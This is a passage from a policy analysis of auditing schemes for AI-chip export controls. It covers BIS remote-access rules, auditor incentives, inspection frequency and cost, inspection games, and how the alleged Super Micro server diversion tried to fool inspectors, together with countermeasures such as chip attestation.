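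computation = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips

750 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare that figure with the electricity used, which would reveal a large project but not its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald also note that some of the most worrying work, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

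Only the customer knows what its programs do, so it can dispute almost any finding. An auditor could wrongly pass a weapons laboratory that rents a few servers under another name, or wrongly flag a biology company that trains a large protein model, since such heavy use looks odd for a biology laboratory. Monitoring everyone more closely would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group pointed out that a customer could split one job across about ten clusters, so the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower, which would subject many academics and start-ups to scrutiny. An auditor of chipmaking machines would face the same problem.

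### Why the auditor will look where the money is

Suppose BIS put all three statements into one contract and rewarded the auditor for results. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of contract in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which a worker has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

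A simple version for an auditor is:

profit = F + b × L − C(L + U)

Suppose an auditor earns a fixed fee plus a bonus for each hour it spends checking where the chips are, for example through payments for missing chips that it finds. Each extra hour of work costs the firm more than the last as its staff get busier. An hour spent checking who uses the chips and for what adds to the firm's costs and brings in nothing, so a firm that cares only about profit spends no time on it. Instead, the firm keeps adding hours checking location until the next one would cost as much as the bonus. If BIS doubled the bonus, the firm would spend more hours counting servers but still none reading customer contracts.

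Most inspectors are more conscientious than that, and the model allows for workers who will do some work without a bonus. On a flat fee, such an inspector has no reason to prefer either task and can divide the hours as BIS asks. A bonus for location moves those hours to location as well. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat fee can work better than payment by results when an essential task can't be measured.

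The model assumes that both tasks compete for the same hours. If the firm can easily hire separate staff for each, a bonus for checking location takes little effort away from checking users, though it doesn't encourage that work either. Even so, Holmström and Milgrom's remedy seems right for chips. They suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with fixed pay. BIS could reward private firms for accurate results on location and leave the checks on users and uses to salaried officials or specialists on a flat fee. A location inspector who saw a Chinese customer's name on a rack should still have to report it, which would take a few minutes.

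### Fixing the outcome or fixing the procedure

BIS could word the duty as an outcome or as a procedure. An outcome rule would require that no listed server leave its site without permission. A procedure rule would require the auditor to visit twice a year, read 50 randomly chosen serial numbers and file photographs.

An outcome rule lets firms find cheaper methods, and a smuggler cannot satisfy it by filling in forms. But someone has to be able to observe the outcome, and a firm can fail through bad luck. A data centre fails whether its night staff stole ten servers or it sold them itself. Under a procedure rule, a firm knows in advance what it must do, and an official can check from a desk whether it did so. But a firm can complete every step and still miss the diversion, especially if the smuggler knows the procedure.

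Audit procedures also depend on who supplies the information. NYU advises auditors of compliance programmes to ask what pressures might make a source unreliable. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of customer checks, an auditor would confirm that the exporter had investigated every customer above a certain size, but would rely on the exporter, a potentially unreliable source, to report which customers were that large. BIS could find some omissions by comparing the reports with shipping records.

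American export law already uses both outcome rules and procedural rules. The licence requirement sets an outcome, while the rules that depend on a seller's knowledge work more like procedures, because the seller's defence rests on the checks it made. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a $140 million penalty in July 2025 as the first based on an exporter's "reason to know".

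Under Aarne and Grunewald's scheme, the buyer must keep the chips where they belong, and the auditor must carry out its approved plan. The buyer is therefore held to an outcome and the auditor to a procedure, which is fair to an auditor that cannot prevent a theft.

### A chip that never moves

Suppose all 500 servers are in their racks in Malaysia, and the owner rents 300 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai, which uses them over the internet to train its models. The auditor finds every serial number and reports no problem, even though the developer has the computing power that the control was supposed to deny it.

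For several years this appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover selling computing time (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had also advised in general terms that a company providing computing capacity as a service was outside the regulations. Data centres grew quickly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese customers, and these countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

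The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, passed the House in January 2026 but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

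BIS went ahead without either bill. Its interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers advanced chips supplied to data centres anywhere in the world. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre gives companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or 94 of the 500 servers. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so the owner cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several buildings. The Shanghai developer's 300 servers are well over it, while a customer renting 90 servers would be under it.

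The rule treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A server can therefore count as transferred without leaving its rack, which a location audit would not detect. To check compliance, the auditor would have to read the rental contracts and the logs that show which customer had which servers. Counting the servers would be fairly simple, but identifying the customers would be as hard as identifying any owner, and harder if they rent through intermediaries, which the rule also covers.

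The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided that nobody uses them for anything else and the exporter reports the arrangement. An auditor would have to examine what a customer's software does to confirm that a rental qualified.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law.

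### A goal that keeps changing

Between 2023 and 2026, the correct answer for one rack of servers in Malaysia depended on the month:

| Period | Malaysian-owned buyer | Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia | Renting to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No licence | Licence | Apparently allowed |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | No licence | In doubt | Apparently allowed |
| June to mid-November 2026 | No licence | Licence | Apparently allowed |
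| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence | Licence | Licence above about 750 H100s |

The doubt in the second period came from how BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For a year, an auditor could not have been sure whether to report a Chinese subsidiary's servers. The rule itself stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and Morgan Lewis warned in February that the government could still start enforcing it.

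The November rule extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS each month. The change helps the auditor scheme because both legal routes to it depend on a licence requirement, which Malaysian-owned buyers did not face before. But the same rule abolished Validated End-User status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so BIS lost the programme most like the auditor scheme it would be building.

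BIS loosened its policy on the H200, an Nvidia chip less powerful than its newest models, in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for China case by case. An H200 in a Shanghai data centre in December 2025 had almost certainly been smuggled, but by the spring one there might have had a licence. Chips smuggled earlier still did not become lawful, and General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know it was involved in an export violation. The auditor would therefore need a dated list from BIS showing where each serial number is allowed to be.

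A site inspection cannot check some of the conditions on these sales. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and an auditor would need the seller's worldwide sales records to check that. These conditions may apply to few chips so far, since Nvidia said in August that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

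The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the H200 decision leaves the purpose of the controls unclear. The government might want to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or influence the conditions under which it develops. Selling older chips would defeat the first aim but might serve the third.

### Who pays when the rules change

If the Malaysian owner had been renting 300 servers to the Shanghai developer since 2025, about $75 million of its equipment would now need a new authorization. BIS gives existing data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses, the owner loses its main tenant and bears the cost unless its contracts pass it to someone else. Demand for computing may be strong enough for the owner to find another tenant quickly.

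For the seller, the problem is that BIS now says the October 2023 rule already required a licence where one Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The Shanghai developer uses 60 per cent. BIS has asked violators to come forward, and National Law Review calls its position retroactive. Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to any that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Mint.

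The auditor that passed the site in 2025 did nothing wrong, so BIS should not hold the result against it. Each certificate should therefore state the date and the authorization that the auditor checked.

When a forbidden destination becomes a permitted one, companies that obeyed the old rule bear the cost. An exporter that turned down Chinese orders for H200s in 2025 lost sales to smugglers and may not win those customers back. Data centres that prepared for Validated End-User status spent money on a programme that no longer exists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent policy changes in Washington also make it hard for partner countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

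BIS could reduce these costs by writing a notice period into each approval, so that a site stays authorized for, say, a year after a rule changes. Honest owners would have time to adjust, but Chinese customers would also keep their access for another year, which a government that had found a serious gap might not accept.

### The case for a narrow goal

Chatham House argues that hardware controls don't solve the problem even when nobody breaks them, because companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek have learned to build strong models with less computing power. If that is right, neither perfect location audits nor audits of users would achieve much. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and it wants to keep them as one of several measures.

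There is a good case for asking private auditors to prove only where chips are. A data centre in Malaysia that rents out chips can cut off a customer in minutes, and BIS could bring the existing rentals under its new rule because the chips were in places where owners care about future supplies. BIS can do very little about a chip that smugglers have already taken to China. Keeping chips where they are lets the government restrict their use later, even if it has not yet decided how.

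The November rule may also make location checks more important. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that if renting becomes harder, some Chinese companies will return to buying hardware, including from smugglers. Checking who is renting a server also requires knowing where it is.

How much a location goal achieves depends on how much computing power China gets by smuggling and how much by renting. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing capacity inside China, which suggests that smuggling is large enough to justify the cost of the audits. The sources that describe the growth of renting include no comparable estimate.

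The main danger is that people will read too much into a passed audit. A seller accused of ignoring warning signs could present the auditor's certificate as proof that its customer was reliable, even if the auditor had only counted servers. BIS could prevent this by requiring each certificate to state that it covers only location and by refusing to accept it as evidence about the user.

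## How many inspections does it take to catch a diversion?

If auditors must prove where the chips are, BIS has to decide how often they should inspect them. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This is a detection probability, the chance of discovering a diversion within a stated period. The period matters as much as the percentage, since a 95 per cent chance within five years would be of little use. They expect the inspections to cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price.

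### Rebuilding the estimate

Suppose the auditor has the same chance, p, of visiting a site in any month, and that a visit always reveals missing chips. The chance that the auditor stays away for six months in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself six times. For that to be 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Each site therefore needs a 39 per cent chance of a visit every month, or 4.7 visits a year on average. If 70 visits a month cover 39 per cent of the sites, there are about 178 sites. A million chips spread equally over those sites would be 5,600 chips per site, or 700 eight-chip servers, somewhat more than the Malaysian company's 500. If an auditor picked its dates entirely at random, some sites would get two visits in one month, and the auditor would need about a quarter more visits.

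At 840 visits a year, $2.5 million pays for visits at about $3,000 each. If $2.5 million is 0.005 per cent of the purchase value, a million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each. At the lower price of $31,000 a chip in Epoch AI's largest smuggling case, the audits would still cost only 0.008 per cent of the purchase value.

### How many servers to open

An inspector on site can count the servers to find out whether any are missing, but a count won't show whether some are dummies. To find dummies, the inspector has to open servers or run them, and nobody will do this for all 500.

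If 5 per cent of the servers are fakes, each one the inspector picks at random has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. The inspector needs enough picks that the chance of finding only genuine ones falls to 5 per cent:

number to check = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, so 59

The formula assumes a very large site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, uses a version for a limited stock:

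number to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of bad ones the inspector wants to be able to catch, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With β set at 5 per cent, the inspector must open 57 of the Malaysian company's 500 servers if 25 are fake, and 58 of 700 if 35 are fake. The sample hardly grows with the site as long as the share of fakes stays the same, but it grows quickly as the share falls. If only five of the 500 servers are fake, the inspector must open 226, and if only one is fake, 475.

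A sample with no errors therefore puts an upper limit on the likely error rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) sampled 76 of the 17,801 licence applications for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that BIS had approved contrary to the rules. By the same arithmetic, at 95 per cent confidence, up to 3.9 per cent of the approvals, or about 690, could still have been wrong.

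Checking 59 servers lowers the overall estimate only slightly. If each visit has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the fakes, the six-month figure drops from 95 to about 94 per cent.

### Is $3,000 enough for a visit?

Few published figures exist to compare it with. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) designed a government-run inspection programme and assumed each employee would cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads. Over 220 working days that is roughly $1,360 a day, so $3,000 covers a little more than two days of one person's time, without travel. CNAS also allowed up to ten minutes to examine a chip. At that speed, 59 servers would take one inspector ten hours, or two inspectors most of a day.

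$3,000 looks possible but tight. An inspection firm with staff in Kuala Lumpur, paid at local rates, could probably manage it, but a firm that had to fly a team in could not. Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Grunewald also co-wrote a scheme that makes random visits the basic standard, which is hard to reconcile with that position.

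The exact price of a visit matters little because the chips are so expensive. At $10,000 a visit, inspections for a million chips would cost $8.4 million a year, or 0.017 per cent of the chips' value. At $30,000 a visit, they would cost 0.05 per cent.

### Many small sites

Aarne and Grunewald describe their cost estimate as an upper bound, since auditors would look for cheaper methods. But the estimate is much more sensitive to the number of sites than to the price of a visit, and an error in the number of sites could easily make it too low. A site with eight chips needs as many visits as one with 8,000 for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

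| Chips at each site | Sites per million chips | Visits a year | Cost at $3,000 a visit | Share of purchase value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 178 | 840 | $2.5 million | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,700 | $14 million | 0.03% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 47,000 | $140 million | 0.3% |
| 8 | 125,000 | 590,000 | $1.8 billion | 3.5% |

The Malaysian company, with 4,000 chips at one site, would pay about $14,000 a year for 4.7 visits, which is still trivial compared with the cost of the chips. A university with one server would pay the same amount, or 3.5% of its $400,000 purchase.

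Aarne and Grunewald propose inspecting larger sites more often, which reduces the number of visits needed. Suppose that 90 sites hold 10,000 chips each and another 1,000 sites hold 100 each. Giving every site a 39 per cent chance of inspection each month would take about 430 visits a month. If only the average chip needed a 95 per cent chance of detection within six months, about 170 visits a month would be enough. The auditor would visit each large site in two months out of three and each small one about once every nine months. Diversion from a large site would almost certainly be detected within six months, but diversion from a small site would have only a 52 per cent chance of detection.

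But an average over all chips overstates the protection, because smugglers do not divert chips at random. Anyone who knows the auditor's priorities will use a small site, which suits the shell companies that CNAS described. BIS should set the target for each site, or at least for each class of site, even though this would raise the annual cost in this example from $6 million to about $15 million, on chips worth $50 billion.

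CNAS's 2023 programme avoids the problem of small sites by sampling chips. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers, draw some at random every two weeks, and require the owners to post those chips to an American office at short notice. With S chips in the world and N of them missing, the number to draw for a given confidence is:

ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, inspectors need to check 229 chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. CNAS put the cost at about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff in 30 offices.

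The number of checks is low because many chips are missing. CNAS also wrote that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year. To be 90 per cent sure of detecting 100 missing chips in a million, BIS would have to sample about 23,000 every six months, or 46,000 a year, which is more than the 30,000 a year that CNAS had planned for. A site visit is better at catching small diversions because one count covers thousands of chips.

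### When a visit can be fooled

Everything so far assumes that an inspector who arrives will see what is wrong. The IAEA splits detection into two steps, both of which must succeed. The selection probability is the chance that the inspector looks at a bad item, and the identification probability is the chance that the inspector then recognizes it as bad.

If a diverter fills the racks with dummy servers that fool inspectors on half of all visits, and the outcome of each visit is independent, the chance of detection falls from 39 to just under 20 per cent a month, and from 95 to 73 per cent over six months. Doubling the number of visits would restore the six-month chance to 95 per cent and cost BIS another $2.5 million a year.

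Suppose instead that half of all diverters are clumsy and any visit catches them, while the other half have a method that works every time, such as a bribed escort who steers the inspector to the genuine racks. The average visit still fails half the time, but the chance of catching a diverter within six months is 47.5 per cent, and even daily visits to every site would raise it only to 50 per cent.

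An auditor cannot tell from its own results which of these two situations it is in. This is a strong reason to vary the kind of check as well as the date, because two different methods are less likely to both fail against the same diverter. Using a second firm would help for the same reason.

Inspectors could also treat more oddities as suspicious, but this would cause more false alarms. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests very low, for example at 1 per cent, because its staff have to investigate every one. At 1 per cent, 840 visits a year would produce about eight false alarms. At 5 per cent they would produce 42, probably more than the number of sites with a real diversion, and BIS agents would have to investigate them all.

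### From detection to deterrence

A smuggler who expects to be caught may still go ahead. In *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the inspected party can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Smugglers have usually sold the chips long before a visit and keep the money, so for them diversion pays when:

gain > detection probability × penalty

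Suppose the Malaysian company resells 70 of its 500 servers, and those 70 cost it $17.5 million. At Epoch AI's resale prices of 1.5 or 2 times the original, it gains $8.75 million or $17.5 million. The maximum civil penalty is $35 million, so with a 95 per cent chance of detection the expected penalty is about $33 million, which is more than the company gains at either price.

The inequality assumes that every detection ends in a full penalty, so it needs another factor, the chance that BIS collects it. The table gives the lowest chance of collection that would still deter the company.

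| Chance of detection within six months | Resale at 1.5 times the price | Resale at twice the price |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (every visit works) | 26% | 53% |
| 73% (each visit fooled half the time) | 34% | 68% |
| 47.5% (half of diverters never caught) | 53% | Cannot deter |

Delay weakens the deterrent further. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that a typical case takes four to five years. If the smuggler discounts future losses at 15 per cent a year, a $35 million penalty in five years' time is equivalent to $17.4 million today. Even if a penalty were certain to follow detection, a 95 per cent chance of detection would make the expected penalty $16.5 million, less than the gain at the higher resale price. Faster cases might therefore deter as much as more inspections would.

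Black-market prices could also be higher. The Republic of Agora (2024) gives a hypothetical example of an H100 that sells on the black market for three times its retail value, a markup of $80,000 on an implied retail price of $40,000. That markup equals the maximum financial penalty per chip on a large sale, so no detection probability below 100 per cent would deter a smuggler who thought only about money. The risk of prison would change this calculation for smugglers American prosecutors can reach.

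A large penalty does little to deter a shell company, which can lose only the assets it has. If the buyer is a front with $100,000 in the bank and no other assets, its expected loss at 95 per cent detection is at most $95,000, against a gain of at least $8.75 million. Raising detection to 100 per cent adds only $5,000 to that loss. For the expected loss to exceed the gain at 95 per cent detection, there would have to be between $9.2 million and $18.4 million to seize. A guarantor, who must pay a set sum if the goods are diverted, is therefore an obvious addition to the scheme.

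### Finding out too late

By the time the auditor reports 70 missing servers, they may have been in Shenzhen for months. If their 560 chips were H100s running at half speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in six months. Reporting the loss does not recover the servers, and the chips would keep working for years.

The IAEA's goals for detecting diverted nuclear material have a quantity and a time limit. The quantity is roughly what a state needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The time limit depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set standard detection goals of one month for material that could go almost directly into a weapon, three months for the same material in spent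 fuel, and one year for the rest. The detection probabilities it aims for are lower than Aarne and Grunewald's. The current glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 per cent as the common low, medium and high levels.

The time limits are supposed to give governments a chance to act before a bomb exists. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from NPEC, a Washington think tank on nuclear proliferation, points out that conversion times leave out the days needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, so the real margin is slightly wider. A server needs no conversion and works as soon as somebody plugs it in, so it leaves no such margin.

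By the IAEA's logic, BIS would have to detect a diversion within days. Detecting 95 per cent of diversions within one month would take about 2,000 visits a year to the 178 sites and cost $6 million. Doing so within one week would take about 8,800 visits and cost $26 million, which is only 0.05 per cent of the chips' value. The harder problems are that data centres would have inspectors in the building every week, and that a server can reach China by lorry and cargo flight in less time than that. Avellar and Grunewald suggest monitoring chips remotely through signal delay and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The network of trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This approach would make detection much faster for chips that are switched on, but it would not help with servers still in a warehouse.

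The IAEA has had trouble meeting its own limits for detecting diversion. NPPP (2014), a University of Texas research project on nuclear proliferation, wrote that considerable doubt remained about whether the agency could detect a missing bomb's worth of material in time, even at the relatively few plants that process nuclear fuel. FDD (2017) reported that the agency's overall evaluations give more weight to the quantity goal than to the time limit.

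Late detection still has some value because it stops the next delivery. If a front company diverts 70 servers a month and keeps reordering, an auditor with a 39 per cent chance of visiting each month would catch it after two and a half months on average, when it has diverted about 180 servers. Without audits, it would divert 840 in a year. If its dummy servers fool the auditor on half the visits, it would divert about 360 before being caught. The figures of 180 and 360 assume that BIS stops deliveries at once, and each month of delay would add another 70 servers.

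BIS would also have to choose how large a loss inspections should detect, as the IAEA did. It could use the limit in its rule on remote access, which is equivalent to 94 servers. If 94 of the Malaysian company's 500 servers were fakes, an inspector would need to open only 16 to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one. A smuggler could take 90 servers from each of several sites, so BIS would have to add up the losses across a buyer's sites.

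### A smuggler who watches the calendar

A visit every six months on a fixed date would detect any lasting loss within six months with certainty, and take only 30 visits a month instead of 70. The extra 40 visits are needed to keep the dates unpredictable. An owner who knows the date can borrow servers for the day or have the dummies ready, and can time the theft for the day after the inspector leaves.

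Inspection games, a branch of game theory that developed around arms control, are used to calculate how much surprise helps an inspector. The survey *Inspection games* treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can tamper with the data. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) model inspections as a sequence of moves in which time to detection matters.

Suppose a site has a full stocktake every 31 December, which finds any diversion, and the auditor can afford one visit in between. If the visit is always on 1 July, a smuggler who diverts goods on 2 January or 2 July has six months before anyone notices. If the auditor instead picks the date at random between January and mid-August, with later dates somewhat more likely, the smuggler has at most 4.4 months on average, whichever day he chooses. *Imperfect inspection games over time* extends a model of this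 kind to inspections that can miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, when the inspected party can count them. With two visits in six months, one planned theft, and a penalty equal to the theft's value, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of 27 per cent. If no visit takes place, the probability rises to 31 per cent in the second month, then 36 and 43 per cent, and in the last two months both visits are certain. The thief can still expect 45 per cent of what the theft would earn with no inspector. If the penalty is ten times the theft's value, his expectation falls to 6 per cent, and the inspector can save visits for later, with the best probability for the first month falling to 9 per cent.

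The model makes violations harder to detect than they would be in chip audits, because in the model a visit catches a violation only in the month it happens, whereas an auditor could still discover a missing server months later. The model is much better suited to a data centre that rents servers to a forbidden customer for a few weeks. It implies that auditors would need to visit far more often if they had to check who uses the servers as well as where they are.

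Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector can bind itself in advance to the random schedule, the other side does best to obey the rules as long as any visits remain. An inspector who is free to decide each month will be tempted to skip visits once violations become rare, and the other side knows this. An audit plan approved by BIS, with penalties for skipped visits, binds the inspector in this way.

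But "as long as any visits remain" is a serious limit, because a thief who has counted the last visit of the year is safe until January. The plan should not promise each site a fixed number of visits. If the auditor instead draws lots separately for each site every month, a thief can never know that the year's visits are over. Across 178 sites, the total would usually be between about 57 and 83 visits a month, which a firm can staff for.

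## How can an inspection be deceived, and what makes it harder?

Unpredictable inspection dates stop a smuggler from preparing for a particular visit, but they don't help against one who keeps fake servers ready all year. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server builder Super Micro did roughly this in 2025.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the case and stresses that the charges are only accusations.

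Prosecutors allege that the men had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's site in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, or around 10,000 servers at $250,000 each. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, adds that the servers held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

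As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space. The defendants are also accused of setting out thousands of non-working replica servers for the audits, including one in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

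Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer made an end-use check. Prosecutors say security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the visit, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the officer. The Justice Department describes an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the replicas fooled anyone.

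Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiracy to break export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges that prosecutors announced in March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has apparently moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

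Sun pleaded guilty, but a court has yet to decide what Liaw and Chang knew or did. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Singapore is looking into possible false declarations in server purchases, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the company disputes this.

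If the allegations are true, the same stock of replicas was used against both a company's inspector and a government's. Both came to check boxes and serial numbers, and nobody would have expected to see the servers running because they were supposedly in storage. A second inspection therefore adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first.

### Documents

The cheapest check is to trace a random sample of chips through their paperwork. An auditor compares the licence, invoice, purchase order and statement of use with each other, and then with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving report. Nobody has to enter a data centre, and Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to do much of the reading. They give no cost, but it should be much lower than that of a visit.

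If the documents agree, the auditor knows only that the records are consistent. Comparing documents can still catch an American firm or its foreign subsidiary selling directly to a banned customer, which Avellar and Grunewald consider the most practical use of the method. They think it works only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, since documents can be forged. In the Super Micro case, the false leases were allegedly made to deceive auditors who rely on documents.

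The auditor can get better evidence from people who don't benefit from the sale. A landlord can confirm a lease, and an electricity company can confirm that a building has enough power. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the Malaysian company would need a connection of about 5 megawatts, not counting cooling, to run its 500 servers.

### Site visits

A visit provides stronger evidence because the inspector can touch the equipment. Based on the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the people who meet them against names and credentials the company sent in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works.

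The strongest test, called attestation, uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced AI chip. The inspector switches on a server and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica has no key, so it fails the test even if it carries a real server's serial number. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks during the test, so that a genuine chip elsewhere cannot sign the number instead.

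Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation, because attestation takes more time. To detect a fraud as large as the one alleged, an inspector would need to test only a few servers. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, five chosen at random give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. Detecting a small fraud requires a much larger sample, and a warehouse may not have enough electricity to run more than a few servers at once.

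A visit costs about $3,000 on the earlier estimate, and unpacking and starting servers would add to that. Even a perfect visit shows only that the chips were there that day, at a site the buyer chose to declare. An inspector can still spot problems without a full inventory. For example, a company that has bought 10,000 servers but shows a building that could hold 500 should be investigated.

All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find missing chips, which the story of the "friendly" auditor puts in doubt.

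### Remote video

Video lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions, both of which they rate "medium". In the first, fixed cameras film the racks. The IAEA monitors nuclear material this way, using cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq once monitored missile-engine test stands through remote-controlled cameras. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building and the auditor tells them where to go.

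A good video check shows that what looks like the right equipment is in what looks like the right building. Video is weaker than a visit against replicas, which were allegedly used in the Super Micro case, because the auditor cannot touch the equipment. It also adds a risk, because software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time.

An inspection is harder to deceive when the people being inspected have to improvise. An auditor can ask an employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or turn down an unplanned aisle. Fixed cameras can carry a digital certificate that identifies the device, and each can be placed in view of another, so that anyone who covers one appears on the other. Inspectors at nuclear plants have combined cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around an item, so a cheat must defeat both kinds of sensor at once.

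Suitable cameras are hard to find for now. The ones that nuclear inspectors use are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial model with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it records the place and time. Satellite navigation would be an unreliable way to record the place in any case, because its signals are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Walkthroughs should therefore start outside, where the auditor can recognize the building.

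An auditor could ask the employee to run the attestation test during the call. But that would show only that the chip is genuine and reachable, because the server could be connected to a chip elsewhere.

### Calling chips back at short notice

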